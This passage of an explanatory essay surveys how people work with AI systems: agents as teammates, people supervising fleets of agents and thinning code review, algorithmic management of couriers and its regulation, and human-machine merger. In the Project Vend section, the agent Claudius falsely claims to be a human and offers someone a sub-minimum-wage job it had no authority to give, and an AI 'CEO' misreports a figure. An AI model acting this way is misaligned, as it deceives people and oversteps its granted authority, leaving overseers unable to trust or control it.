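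The 50 per cent figure counts ads per person, and two people together still made about a third more ads than one person with an AI. Ju and Aral also had no group of people working alone, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the agent's help and how much from the time human partners lost agreeing with each other. In pooled results from other experiments, people with AI usually did better than people without it, but those results can't separate these two effects for this task.

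The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared nearly five million times. There was no significant difference in clicks, cost per click or reading time between ads from the two kinds of team. Ju and Aral calculated that better text had raised the click rate of AI-assisted ads by about 1 per cent. Only 0.14 per cent of appearances led to a click, so that is roughly one extra click for every 70,000 appearances.

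People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages than those with a human partner and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. More of their messages were about the task and fewer were about feelings or rapport. Nearly 95 per cent of them correctly guessed that their partner was an AI. Friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human pairs. In pairs with an AI, it was associated with lower output and poorer ratings, and the people who did best kept to the task.

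Shneiderman could use this against the colleague view, since the machine had almost all the powers of a teammate and people got the best work out of it by directing it. But Ju and Aral didn't assign participants a way of talking to the agent, so experienced users of AI may have been both brisker and better at the task. The agent was also an early one, and Ju and Aral expect AI systems to get better with images, so the weakness in pictures is the result least likely to last.

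### Can a machine be a teammate at all?

In these experiments, a machine replaced a human teammate and the researchers measured the output. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that giving a machine this role was a mistake because robots lack what makes a human teammate trustworthy, including humanlike mental models and a sense of self. Human teammates put the group's interests ahead of some of their own. A robot can't do this, however much it contributes, because it has no interests of its own. Groom and Nass expected people who treated a robot as a teammate to find it untrustworthy and reject it. They wanted designers to stop copying the human team and look for arrangements that suited what robots and people each do well.

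Groom and Nass were concerned with what is missing inside the machine, whereas Evans, Robbins and Bryson's complaint about the word "collaboration" concerned who chooses a machine's ends and who owns it. Groom and Nass's objection also applies to Klein's first challenge, which requires an agent to "accept" the team's goals. No invoice agent has ever accepted a goal in the sense of giving something up for it, but an agent might accept one in the sense of reliably acting on it and giving warning before stopping.

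The drone crew results give some support to Groom and Nass's objection, because the machine was weaker at teamwork than at flying. But a machine doesn't obviously need a self to time its messages better. That could be an engineering problem, and Cooke and colleagues treated it as one. The Procter & Gamble trial is stronger evidence against the objection, because people there gained some of the benefits of a partner from a system that had nothing at stake in the result.

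In *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* (2020), the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids asked what people want from a good colleague. They found that a good colleague works well with others towards shared goals, is reliable, knows the job, treats people with respect, makes the day more pleasant with some conversation and supports others when they need it. Nyholm and Smids argued that a robot could meet many of these criteria through its behaviour.

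Their argument compares colleagues with friends and lovers. If we learned that a friend had never felt anything for us, we would think the friendship had been false, but if we learned the same about a courteous, competent colleague, we might be a little hurt and would probably go on working with them. Because the inner lives of colleagues matter less to us, a machine without one comes closer to being a colleague than a friend or lover, and the role is more attainable for it than it first sounds.

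The reply works best for the items that people judge by results, such as whether an agent matches invoices correctly. A clerk who receives a clear warning about a suspicious bill need not wonder whether the agent felt concerned. It is less clear whether the reply works for respect. A machine can avoid insulting or harassing anyone, which is a large part of treating colleagues decently, but its praise may mean little to someone who knows that it would praise anybody.

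Support is harder still, because it sometimes requires a colleague to take a risk. Suppose the finance director asks for figures that will justify dismissing the clerk. A human colleague might take that risk by warning the clerk, arguing on her behalf or refusing to help. The agent would ordinarily compile the figures, whatever its place on the organisation chart. A designer could build an agent that warned the clerk, but companies own their agents, and few would pay for that feature.

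## People as supervisors of machine workers

A finance director may just want the invoices paid, not a machine for a colleague. She may be happy to hand whole jobs to AI agents and judge the results, as she would with staff. Many companies now promote this arrangement, in which one person directs several agents at once. That person mostly gives instructions and checks the work.

### One delegation cycle

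Suppose the director puts a clerk in charge of three agents. One matches invoices to orders, another chases missing delivery records, and a third makes payments. Each job the clerk delegates goes through six steps:

1. She specifies the job. "Pay everything due by Friday" is not enough, because the agents also need to know what to do with disputed bills and which payments they must never make alone.
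2. She or the IT department grants access. The agent that chases delivery records needs the mailbox but not the bank account. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) recommends that IT departments manage agents as they manage staff accounts, with identities and permissions.
3. The agents run. They choose their own steps while she does something else.
4. They report what they did, what they held back and what they couldn't settle. A payment that an agent wrongly treated as routine may appear only as part of a total.
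5. She reviews the work. She can read just the report, or open the invoices and orders behind it. Opening them takes much longer, but she is unlikely to find an error that the agent missed in any other way.
6. She accepts the work or sends it back with better instructions. Redoing a letter to a supplier is cheap if nobody has sent it. Redoing a payment may be impossible.

Review is the easiest step to skimp on, because the company's records will show the clerk's approval whether she spent ten minutes or ten seconds reviewing.

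### The agent boss

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) defines an "agent boss" as someone who builds agents, delegates to them and manages them. Microsoft, which sells software for doing this, predicted that every employee would become one. In its survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, 53 per cent of leaders said productivity had to rise, while 80 per cent of all respondents said they lacked the time or energy to do their work. Microsoft argued that agents could fill this gap if people directed them instead of doing each task themselves.

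There is a good case for having people supervise machine workers. Companies have grown to produce far more than any one person could check, without managers reading everything their staff produce. If machines can do the routine steps, people can concentrate on deciding what is worth doing and handling unusual cases. Junior staff might also direct work years earlier than they otherwise would. Microsoft described one start-up that had a junior marketer use AI to run whole campaigns instead of hiring a chief marketing officer.

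Microsoft's evidence that the arrangement benefits companies is weaker. It reported that 71 per cent of leaders at "Frontier Firms" said their company was thriving, compared with 39 per cent of workers globally. But leaders may well have a more favourable view of any company than workers do. Microsoft also chose these firms partly by whether they believed that agents were key to getting a return on AI.

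A year later Microsoft was more cautious in *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026), which describes four ways of working with AI. An author does the work and asks AI for help with a sentence or a chart. An editor reworks the machine's first draft. A director writes a specification and hands over entire tasks. An orchestrator designs a system in which several agents work in parallel and refer exceptions to a person. Microsoft said companies should match each kind of work to one of these patterns and shouldn't try to turn everyone into an orchestrator.

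It is hard to tell how many people already work as directors or orchestrators. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 per cent said their company was scaling up its use of agents beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the figure stayed at 22 per cent. These figures count companies, so one where a single department runs agents counts the same as one where everybody does.

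Microsoft's 2026 survey classed 16 per cent of respondents as advanced users, who among other things used agents for multi-step work and built multi-agent systems. The share among all workers must be lower, because Microsoft surveyed only office workers who already used AI. The number of active agents on Microsoft's platform grew fifteenfold in a year, but an agent counts as active if someone uses it on just one day in 28.

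### The right to approve and the power to decide

A person still approves every batch of payments, so the director might feel that little has changed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But she will usually hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because she might reject a good proposal and pick something worse.

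In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she accepts his proposal. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the subordinate is informed 90 per cent of the time. A boss who is informed 80 per cent of the time leaves the decision to him in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of cases. If she takes on ten times as many projects and can look properly into only 8 per cent of them, his share rises to 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83 per cent, even though her right to decide hasn't changed.

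Rubber-stamping can be a rational choice as well as a lazy one. Aghion and Tirole showed that an uninformed boss does best by accepting a subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests overlap at all. They also listed conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including an overloaded boss, urgent decisions and multiple bosses. A person running many fast agents faces both overload and urgency, and an agent shared by a whole team, like the one Qadri and colleagues studied, has multiple bosses.

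Supervisors also have less control when they step in late. Aghion and Tirole pointed out that outside examiners of a thesis usually have to accept it if they get involved only once it is finished. A supervisor who first looks at a job when the agent reports is in a similar position.

The subordinates in this theory are human, and AI agents differ from them in ways that mostly favour closer control. Aghion and Tirole argued that a boss could gain from giving up control because people put more effort into finding good projects when they don't expect her to overrule them. A company has no obvious reason to expect this of an AI agent. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing also admits it and recommends doing nothing, whereas an AI agent may recommend paying a bill just as confidently whether or not it found the delivery record. A clerk who approves the agent's recommendations without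 checking them is therefore taking a bigger risk than the boss in the theory.

### How many agents one person can direct

Roboticists have studied a similar problem since before language models existed. Fan-out is their term for the number of machines one person can direct at once without leaving any waiting. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy.

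The number is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If an agent can run unattended for 20 minutes and each check takes 5 minutes, one person can supervise five agents. After checking the first, the person has time to check four others before the first needs attention again.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, instead divided the time a robot is active by the interaction time. If a machine keeps working during the check, it is active for 25 minutes in each round and the answer is again five. If it stops during the check, the answer is four, because they counted only the robots working at any moment and the fifth is idle.

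Longer checks quickly bring the number down. For an agent that can run unattended for 20 minutes:

| Time per check | Agents one person can direct |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 11 |
| 5 minutes | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 3 |
| 20 minutes | 2 |

More capable agents should increase fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, because they can run for longer. But this works only if their running time grows faster than the time needed to check their work, or if people check less of it. When an agent works for 20 minutes and needs a 5-minute check, one person can run five. If it worked for four hours and still needed only a 5-minute check, one person could run 49. Longer runs usually produce more to read, however, and if the check grew in proportion, to an hour, one person could again run only five.

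*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) presents the formula as an attempt to predict an upper limit for identical vehicles that work independently. Actual numbers are lower, partly because switching between robots takes time. Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots to choose one, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and telling it. The first two tend to take longer as the number of robots grows. If our clerk needs 2 minutes to remember where an agent had got to, her 5-minute check takes 7 minutes, and she can manage only three agents without keeping one waiting.

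People also interrupt machines sooner than they need to. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck, but the result was too high because users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end. Users also often gave a robot short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

The formula also assumes that the machines need attention one at a time. If all five agents stop at once, the last waits 20 minutes before anyone looks at it. AI agents are more likely than independent robots to fail together, because several may run on the same model or follow the same mistaken instruction. The formula doesn't measure the quality of the checks either, so a manager could justify assigning 11 agents to one clerk on paper by allowing her only 2 minutes for each.

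### Review as the limit

Programmers were among the first to delegate much of their work to agents, and they keep unusually good records of who checked what. Traditionally, when a programmer proposed a change to shared code (a pull request), a colleague read it before it was added.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. They met this target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

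The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Aghion and Tirole's theory would predict this of reviewers with twice as much to approve, though some of the silent approvals may have come from careful readers who found nothing to say.

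The total volume of pull requests, rather than AI authorship itself, explains the drop in human review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same person in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance, though the company later began to approve some changes automatically.

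So far, the company hasn't obviously suffered. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These rough measures cover only a few weeks or months, so they would miss faults nobody had noticed yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues concluded that quality hadn't suddenly collapsed, but they didn't rule out slower damage.

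AI also accounted for only part of the doubling. Developers chose when to start using it, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that it raised an individual's output about 1.5-fold by the end. The company was an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. Its monthly spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

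Similar patterns appear in the public records of open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI had a human reviewer other than the author, a rate that held steady from early 2024. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30 per cent. Their work was already reviewed less than others' before agents arrived, so only part of the gap is new. AI-written pull requests in general had a somewhat lower review rate, but this difference vanished when the researchers weighted their figures by contributor, which again suggests that a few very productive people account for much of it.

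*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. When people wrote changes without AI, contributors with little ownership faced slower reviews and more scrutiny than core members.

### More code, fewer products

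If checking limits output, gains should shrink between the first draft and the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. The total gain reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But the same developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out 30 per cent more releases.

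Demirer and colleagues attributed the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and at zero neither could replace the other at all. To get a feel for 0.25, take a standard production formula with that elasticity and suppose that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* start out equal and equally important:

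output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output rises by about 21 per cent. If *A* grows without limit, output rises by only 26 per cent. The exact figures depend on giving *A* and *H* equal weight. But any such formula with an elasticity this low has a ceiling on output that only more human effort or a different way of working can raise.

Other things may also have held releases back. When code is easy to produce, people are encouraged to start experiments they never mean to publish, and an agent may save its work more often than a person would. Demirer and colleagues also looked outside GitHub at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Human reviewers can't fully explain that result, because total use also depends on whether people want the apps.

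Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has run into the same limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, a machine that writes it instantly makes the whole job at most five times faster. Any further speedup has to come from faster review or less of it.

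### The strain on the supervisor

Microsoft warned in 2025 that too many agents per person would overwhelm people's judgment and could burn them out. It proposed that companies track a "human-agent ratio" for each kind of work, but it didn't say what the ratio should be.

There is some evidence that AI is tiring people. In McKinsey's survey, 47 per cent of middle managers and individual contributors reported at least one strain from using AI at work, such as mental fatigue, stress or feeling overwhelmed by the volume of its output, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about AI tools of every kind, so the results don't separate people who supervise agents from those who read chatbot drafts. The gap still matters in companies where executives decide how many agents each clerk will supervise, because the executives are less likely to feel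 the strain themselves.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of developers' activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent, and they were active on about one more day a month. This suggests that agents hadn't simply freed up people's time, though it doesn't measure exhaustion, and many may have been enjoying themselves. Any tiredness would add to the inattention that Fitts and his colleagues expected of human monitors.

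He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can go in without a human reading them. The clerk could do something similar. Suppose her agents have lined up 300 payments overnight and she has an hour to check them. Spending 12 seconds on each would tell her very little. She could instead choose 12 at random and spend 5 minutes checking each against the order and the delivery record. If a misunderstanding had spoiled a third of the payments, she would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one bad payment. If only one of the 300 bills were fraudulent, her chance of picking it would be 4 per cent, so she would still want a lock on large payments and new bank accounts.

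## The machine as a manager

Under a machine manager, software would decide how a clerk spends her hour of checking, a choice she makes herself when she supervises agents. It would send her the next invoice, time her, score the result and perhaps adjust her bonus. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Malone's traffic lights are a very simple case, and ride and delivery apps are a much more complete one. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Algorithmic management has also spread from driving and delivery to cleaning, care work and translation.

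People still run these companies. Their directors choose the aim, such as delivering more meals at lower cost, and the software takes over the work of the dispatcher and the shift supervisor.

### One delivery

In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) reviewed research on software that manages people. They started from an older theory that employers control work by directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. They found that algorithms do each of these in two ways. Algorithms direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

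The app immediately starts logging where she is, how fast she moves and how long she takes to answer an offer. Her phone's motion sensors can show how she rides. Uber has used braking and acceleration data to judge whether its drivers were driving erratically.

The app then offers her an order and restricts her to choosing from what it displays. Uber didn't show drivers the passenger's destination before they accepted a trip, so they could hardly tell whether it would be profitable.

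A recommendation leaves the worker a choice but pushes her towards one option. An app might suggest that a courier wait near the station, where it predicts more orders. Some recommendations protect people, as when Uber urged drivers to go home after three passengers in a row had reported feeling unsafe. Others are hard to avoid, as when Uber and Lyft assigned drivers their next ride before the current one had ended. Drivers could pause this feature, but it started again after they logged back in and accepted a ride.

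The customer gives our courier three stars because the food is cold. The kitchen was slow, but the rating goes on her record. Workers often can't rate customers in return. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, clients could rate workers but not the reverse, so workers had no ratings to warn them about clients who refused to pay.

Her score then affects whether the platform rewards or replaces her. A reward might be a bonus for five more deliveries before midnight, or first pick of next week's shifts. Replacing her means closing her account and giving her orders to somebody else. With thousands of couriers logged in, the company may not notice that she has gone. If she keeps her account, tonight's record carries over to her next shift.

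### The case for it

Software can match thousands of couriers to thousands of dinners on a Friday night, which no human dispatcher could do. It can also change the plan every few seconds as people log in, cancel or get stuck in traffic. Kellogg and colleagues found that economists and management scholars had mostly written about such benefits, including better decisions and cheaper coordination.

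One example is Crisis Text Line, a charity that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors. Its software searched past messages for signs that someone would need emergency help. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely to predict this than "suicide", a pattern few human supervisors would have guessed. The software began moving messages containing the word up the queue, which helped cut the wait for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

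The result is impressive, but the setting was unusually favourable. The charity, the volunteers and the texters all wanted the most urgent message answered first, and nobody's pay depended on the order. A delivery company gains by paying couriers less per delivery, so software that serves the company well may be bad for couriers.

Defenders can also point to consistency. A human dispatcher might save the best orders for friends, whereas software can apply one rule to every courier at any hour. But the rule may be unfair, especially if it was learned from biased records. Kellogg and colleagues noted that researchers lacked the comparisons to tell when these systems were better or worse than the processes they replaced.

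### The case against it

People who work under a human boss can usually find out what is expected of them. Kellogg and colleagues gave three reasons why people who work under an algorithm often can't: companies keep the rules secret, most workers lack the training to understand them, and even specialists can't fully explain what some machine-learning systems have learned.

One field study took place at a telecommunications company that used a machine-learning model to tell its salespeople which customers to approach. The salespeople earned part of their income from commission. The advice often contradicted their own judgment, and they couldn't see the reasons for it, so they only pretended to follow it. The company eventually fired many of them. The salespeople may have been wrong about the customers, but a manager who could explain the advice might have persuaded them.

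The figures on pay and pressure come mostly from surveys. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), an appeal to European governments, cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. In Human Rights Watch's own research in the United States and a dozen other countries, workers described waiting unpaid for orders for 30 to 50 per cent of their hours. Some said that bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe jobs.

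Unpaid waiting can explain a lot of the low pay. A courier who clears €8 an hour while carrying food, but spends half her shift waiting, makes €4 an hour overall. The platform pays nothing for this waiting, so it has little reason to limit how many couriers log in.

None of this shows that software is a harsher boss than a person would be. A human dispatcher who paid by the delivery could leave couriers waiting just as long, and the French survey didn't include couriers who worked for one. The evidence on surveillance relates more directly to the software. According to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, found that over 40 per cent of platform workers reported intrusive monitoring, little autonomy and work that the app had turned into a game.

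A courier who thinks her score is wrong may also have no one to tell. Kellogg and colleagues found that restrictions built into online platforms often kept workers from ever speaking to a human manager.

### An AI agent in charge of a shop

Delivery software works within a narrow set of choices set by a company. A language model can take a broad instruction, such as to make a profit, and work out how to carry it out. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tried this with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which a version of Claude ran the shop for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes part of the instructions, which told the model that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

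The agent, which the companies named Claudius, lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Phase two of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the business did better. The companies switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking costs and suppliers, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Claudius found suppliers, set prices and made sales, but it had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

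Claudius also got an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on discounts. In one message, Seymour Cash praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and reported a total of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, but got the remaining gap wrong by about $64.

With Cash in charge, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop the full price. Cash turned down more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started to make money in spite of its CEO. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. Anthropic gave more credit to the compulsory price checks, though it had made so many changes at once that nobody could tell how much each had contributed.

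Several times a person had to step in:

- An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour. That was well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.
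- During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself was now the actual CEO, and the people running the trial had to give the job back to Cash.

The $10 offer is the closest the shop came to managing a human worker, so the trial is much better evidence about AI agents as shopkeepers than as bosses. Also, many of the customers were Anthropic employees trying to trick the agents for fun, and later models may be harder to fool. Still, the agents gave in too easily, which is almost the opposite of what couriers complain about. Anthropic blamed this on the agents' training to be helpful. An AI boss of this kind might listen to a courier who explains that the kitchen was slow,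 but it might also believe a courier who made up that excuse.

Some companies already give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. A legal note in The National Law Review advises employers that the employee who deployed an agent is responsible for its mistakes, even if the agent sits above her on the chart and could give her orders.

### What the law reserves for a person

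Lawmakers in Europe and California have focused on machine managers' decisions to punish or dismiss workers. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), applies to work through digital platforms. California's law, as published in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), applies to employers in general but governs fewer decisions.

| | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
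|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | People who work through platforms; most of the rules on software include the self-employed | Employees, in private companies and in government |
| **Decisions that need a person** | Restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract, or anything equally harmful | Discipline and dismissal |
| **What the person must do** | Make the decision | Corroborate the software's output, if the employer relied primarily on it |
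| **What the worker can get** | An explanation, a human contact and a written answer to a request for review within two weeks | Written notice, a human contact and a description of the personal data used |
| **Date** | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 | In operation from 1 July 2027 |

Under the directive, software can still offer our courier orders, price them and rate her, but only a human can decide to close her account. The platform has to give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also tell her which factors carry the most weight in its software. It may not use the software to process data on her emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether she will join a union. The people who oversee the software need the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This requirement is separate from the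 rule on human oversight in the EU's AI Act.

The directive also makes it easier for her to claim the rights of an employee. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, courts must presume she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts include its use of software to monitor her and make decisions about her, so a company that manages people closely by algorithm will find it harder to call them independent.

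A platform could still offer her fewer and worse orders until she gave up. She could argue that this was "equivalent detriment", which would require a human decision, but a court might have to settle the point. The directive also doesn't say how long the human must spend on each case. Someone who closes 200 accounts in an afternoon on the software's advice has what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but little real authority.

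Most couriers don't yet have these rights in national law. Europinione reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and according to Human Rights Watch, Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays over a separate directive on whistle-blowers.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The year before, he had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. According to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on companies that used even harmless tools. Legislators narrowed the new bill as well. Earlier drafts protected "workers" and covered account deactivation, whereas the final rules protect "employees" and cover discipline and termination. The law will therefore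 probably not help drivers who are legally independent contractors.

The law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Once someone has shown that the software was used in the decision, an employer that claims it played only a minor part has to prove it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large company could easily afford, though courts can also award damages.

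The weakest part of the law may be the word "corroborate", because the law lets the reviewer use the same data the software used. Suppose a machine manager recommends dismissing an invoice clerk because she settles disputes too slowly. The reviewer opens the time log, sees that she is slow and confirms the recommendation. A reviewer who opened her files instead might discover that the software had been sending her the hardest disputes.

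## Merging people with machines

A clerk who checks a machine's work has to read what it did, think about it, and type or say her answer. By then the machine may have finished another hundred cases. Some people think she can keep up only by merging with it, so that the two act and decide as one.

The word "cyborg" comes from *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), in which Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline suggested that astronauts could use drugs and implanted devices to adapt their bodies to space, instead of taking an earthlike environment with them. The devices would regulate the body automatically, "leaving man free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

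The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted machines to do some of the thinking too. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he looked forward to "the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". He expected microscopic robots in the brain to link it to computers outside the skull, where most of a person's thinking would eventually happen.

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that it exists to build a link fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". "We have a bandwidth problem," he said, because communicating through one's fingers is too slow.

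Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because people and machines would then be one team. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that this assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. This is a good objection, because Altman gave people a reason to want a merger, but a machine that was already far ahead would seem to gain little from a slow partner. If people could control what the machine wanted, they might not need to merge with it.

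Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to connect ordinary people's brains to AI. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reported in January 2026 that the company had raised $252 million, partly from OpenAI. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, called such a device "equally important as AGI itself", meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Musk, Altman and Blania all have a stake in companies that would sell such devices. But Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* raises the same worry about falling behind, and doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world without "the accelerated fusion of man and machine".

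### Three things called merger

Altman wrote that people might merge with machines by plugging electrodes into their brains, or just by becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merger had already begun, since people take instructions from their phones about what to do and when. "Merger" can mean relying on devices outside the body (such as phones), getting implants, or copying a mind into a computer.

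The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for counting outside devices as part of the mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that someone else would recall. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. They didn't think every handy object qualified. The notebook did because Otto always has it with him, finds things in it easily and trusts its contents automatically, and because he wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true.

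An AI system fits this description badly, because the clerk didn't write its answers and may never have seen them before. The condition about automatic trust should also worry her employer. For the system to become more like part of her mind than a separate adviser, she would have to accept its answers as readily as her own memories, which means she would no longer check them.

An implant changes the route that information takes between a person and a machine, but it doesn't necessarily join them more closely. Someone who sends commands through an implant can still read the machine's output on a screen and decide that it is wrong.

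Copying a mind into a computer, known as uploading, would mean scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce what the brain does. Zheng and Meister estimated that recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would take at most about 50 terabytes of storage, which would fit on a few hard disks. But nobody knows how to measure all those strengths in a person, or whether they would be enough to reproduce a mind.

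### How a brain-computer interface works

Musk's kind of merger depends on a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, and links them to a computer. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) describes one used by a man in his forties with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He could no longer speak clearly. The system worked in four steps:

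1. Surgeons implanted four small grids, with 256 electrodes in all, in a part of the brain that controls movement.
2. The man tried to speak. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly, and the electrodes picked up these changes.
3. A decoder, a program that had learned from recordings of his earlier attempts, turned the pattern of activity into words.
4. The words appeared on a screen, and software read them aloud in a voice designed to sound like his own before the illness.

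After half an hour of training on the first day, the decoder got 99.6 per cent of words right, but from a vocabulary of 50 words. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and with another 1.4 hours of training data the decoder was 90.2 per cent accurate. With more training its accuracy reached 97.5 per cent, and was still there more than eight months after the surgery.

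This decoder worked from the man's attempts to speak, which is much less than reading his mind. But attempted speech can be hard to separate from private thought. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a speech decoder has to tell words a person means to say from words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. More electrodes make more of this brain activity readable, which also gives the person more to confirm or reject.

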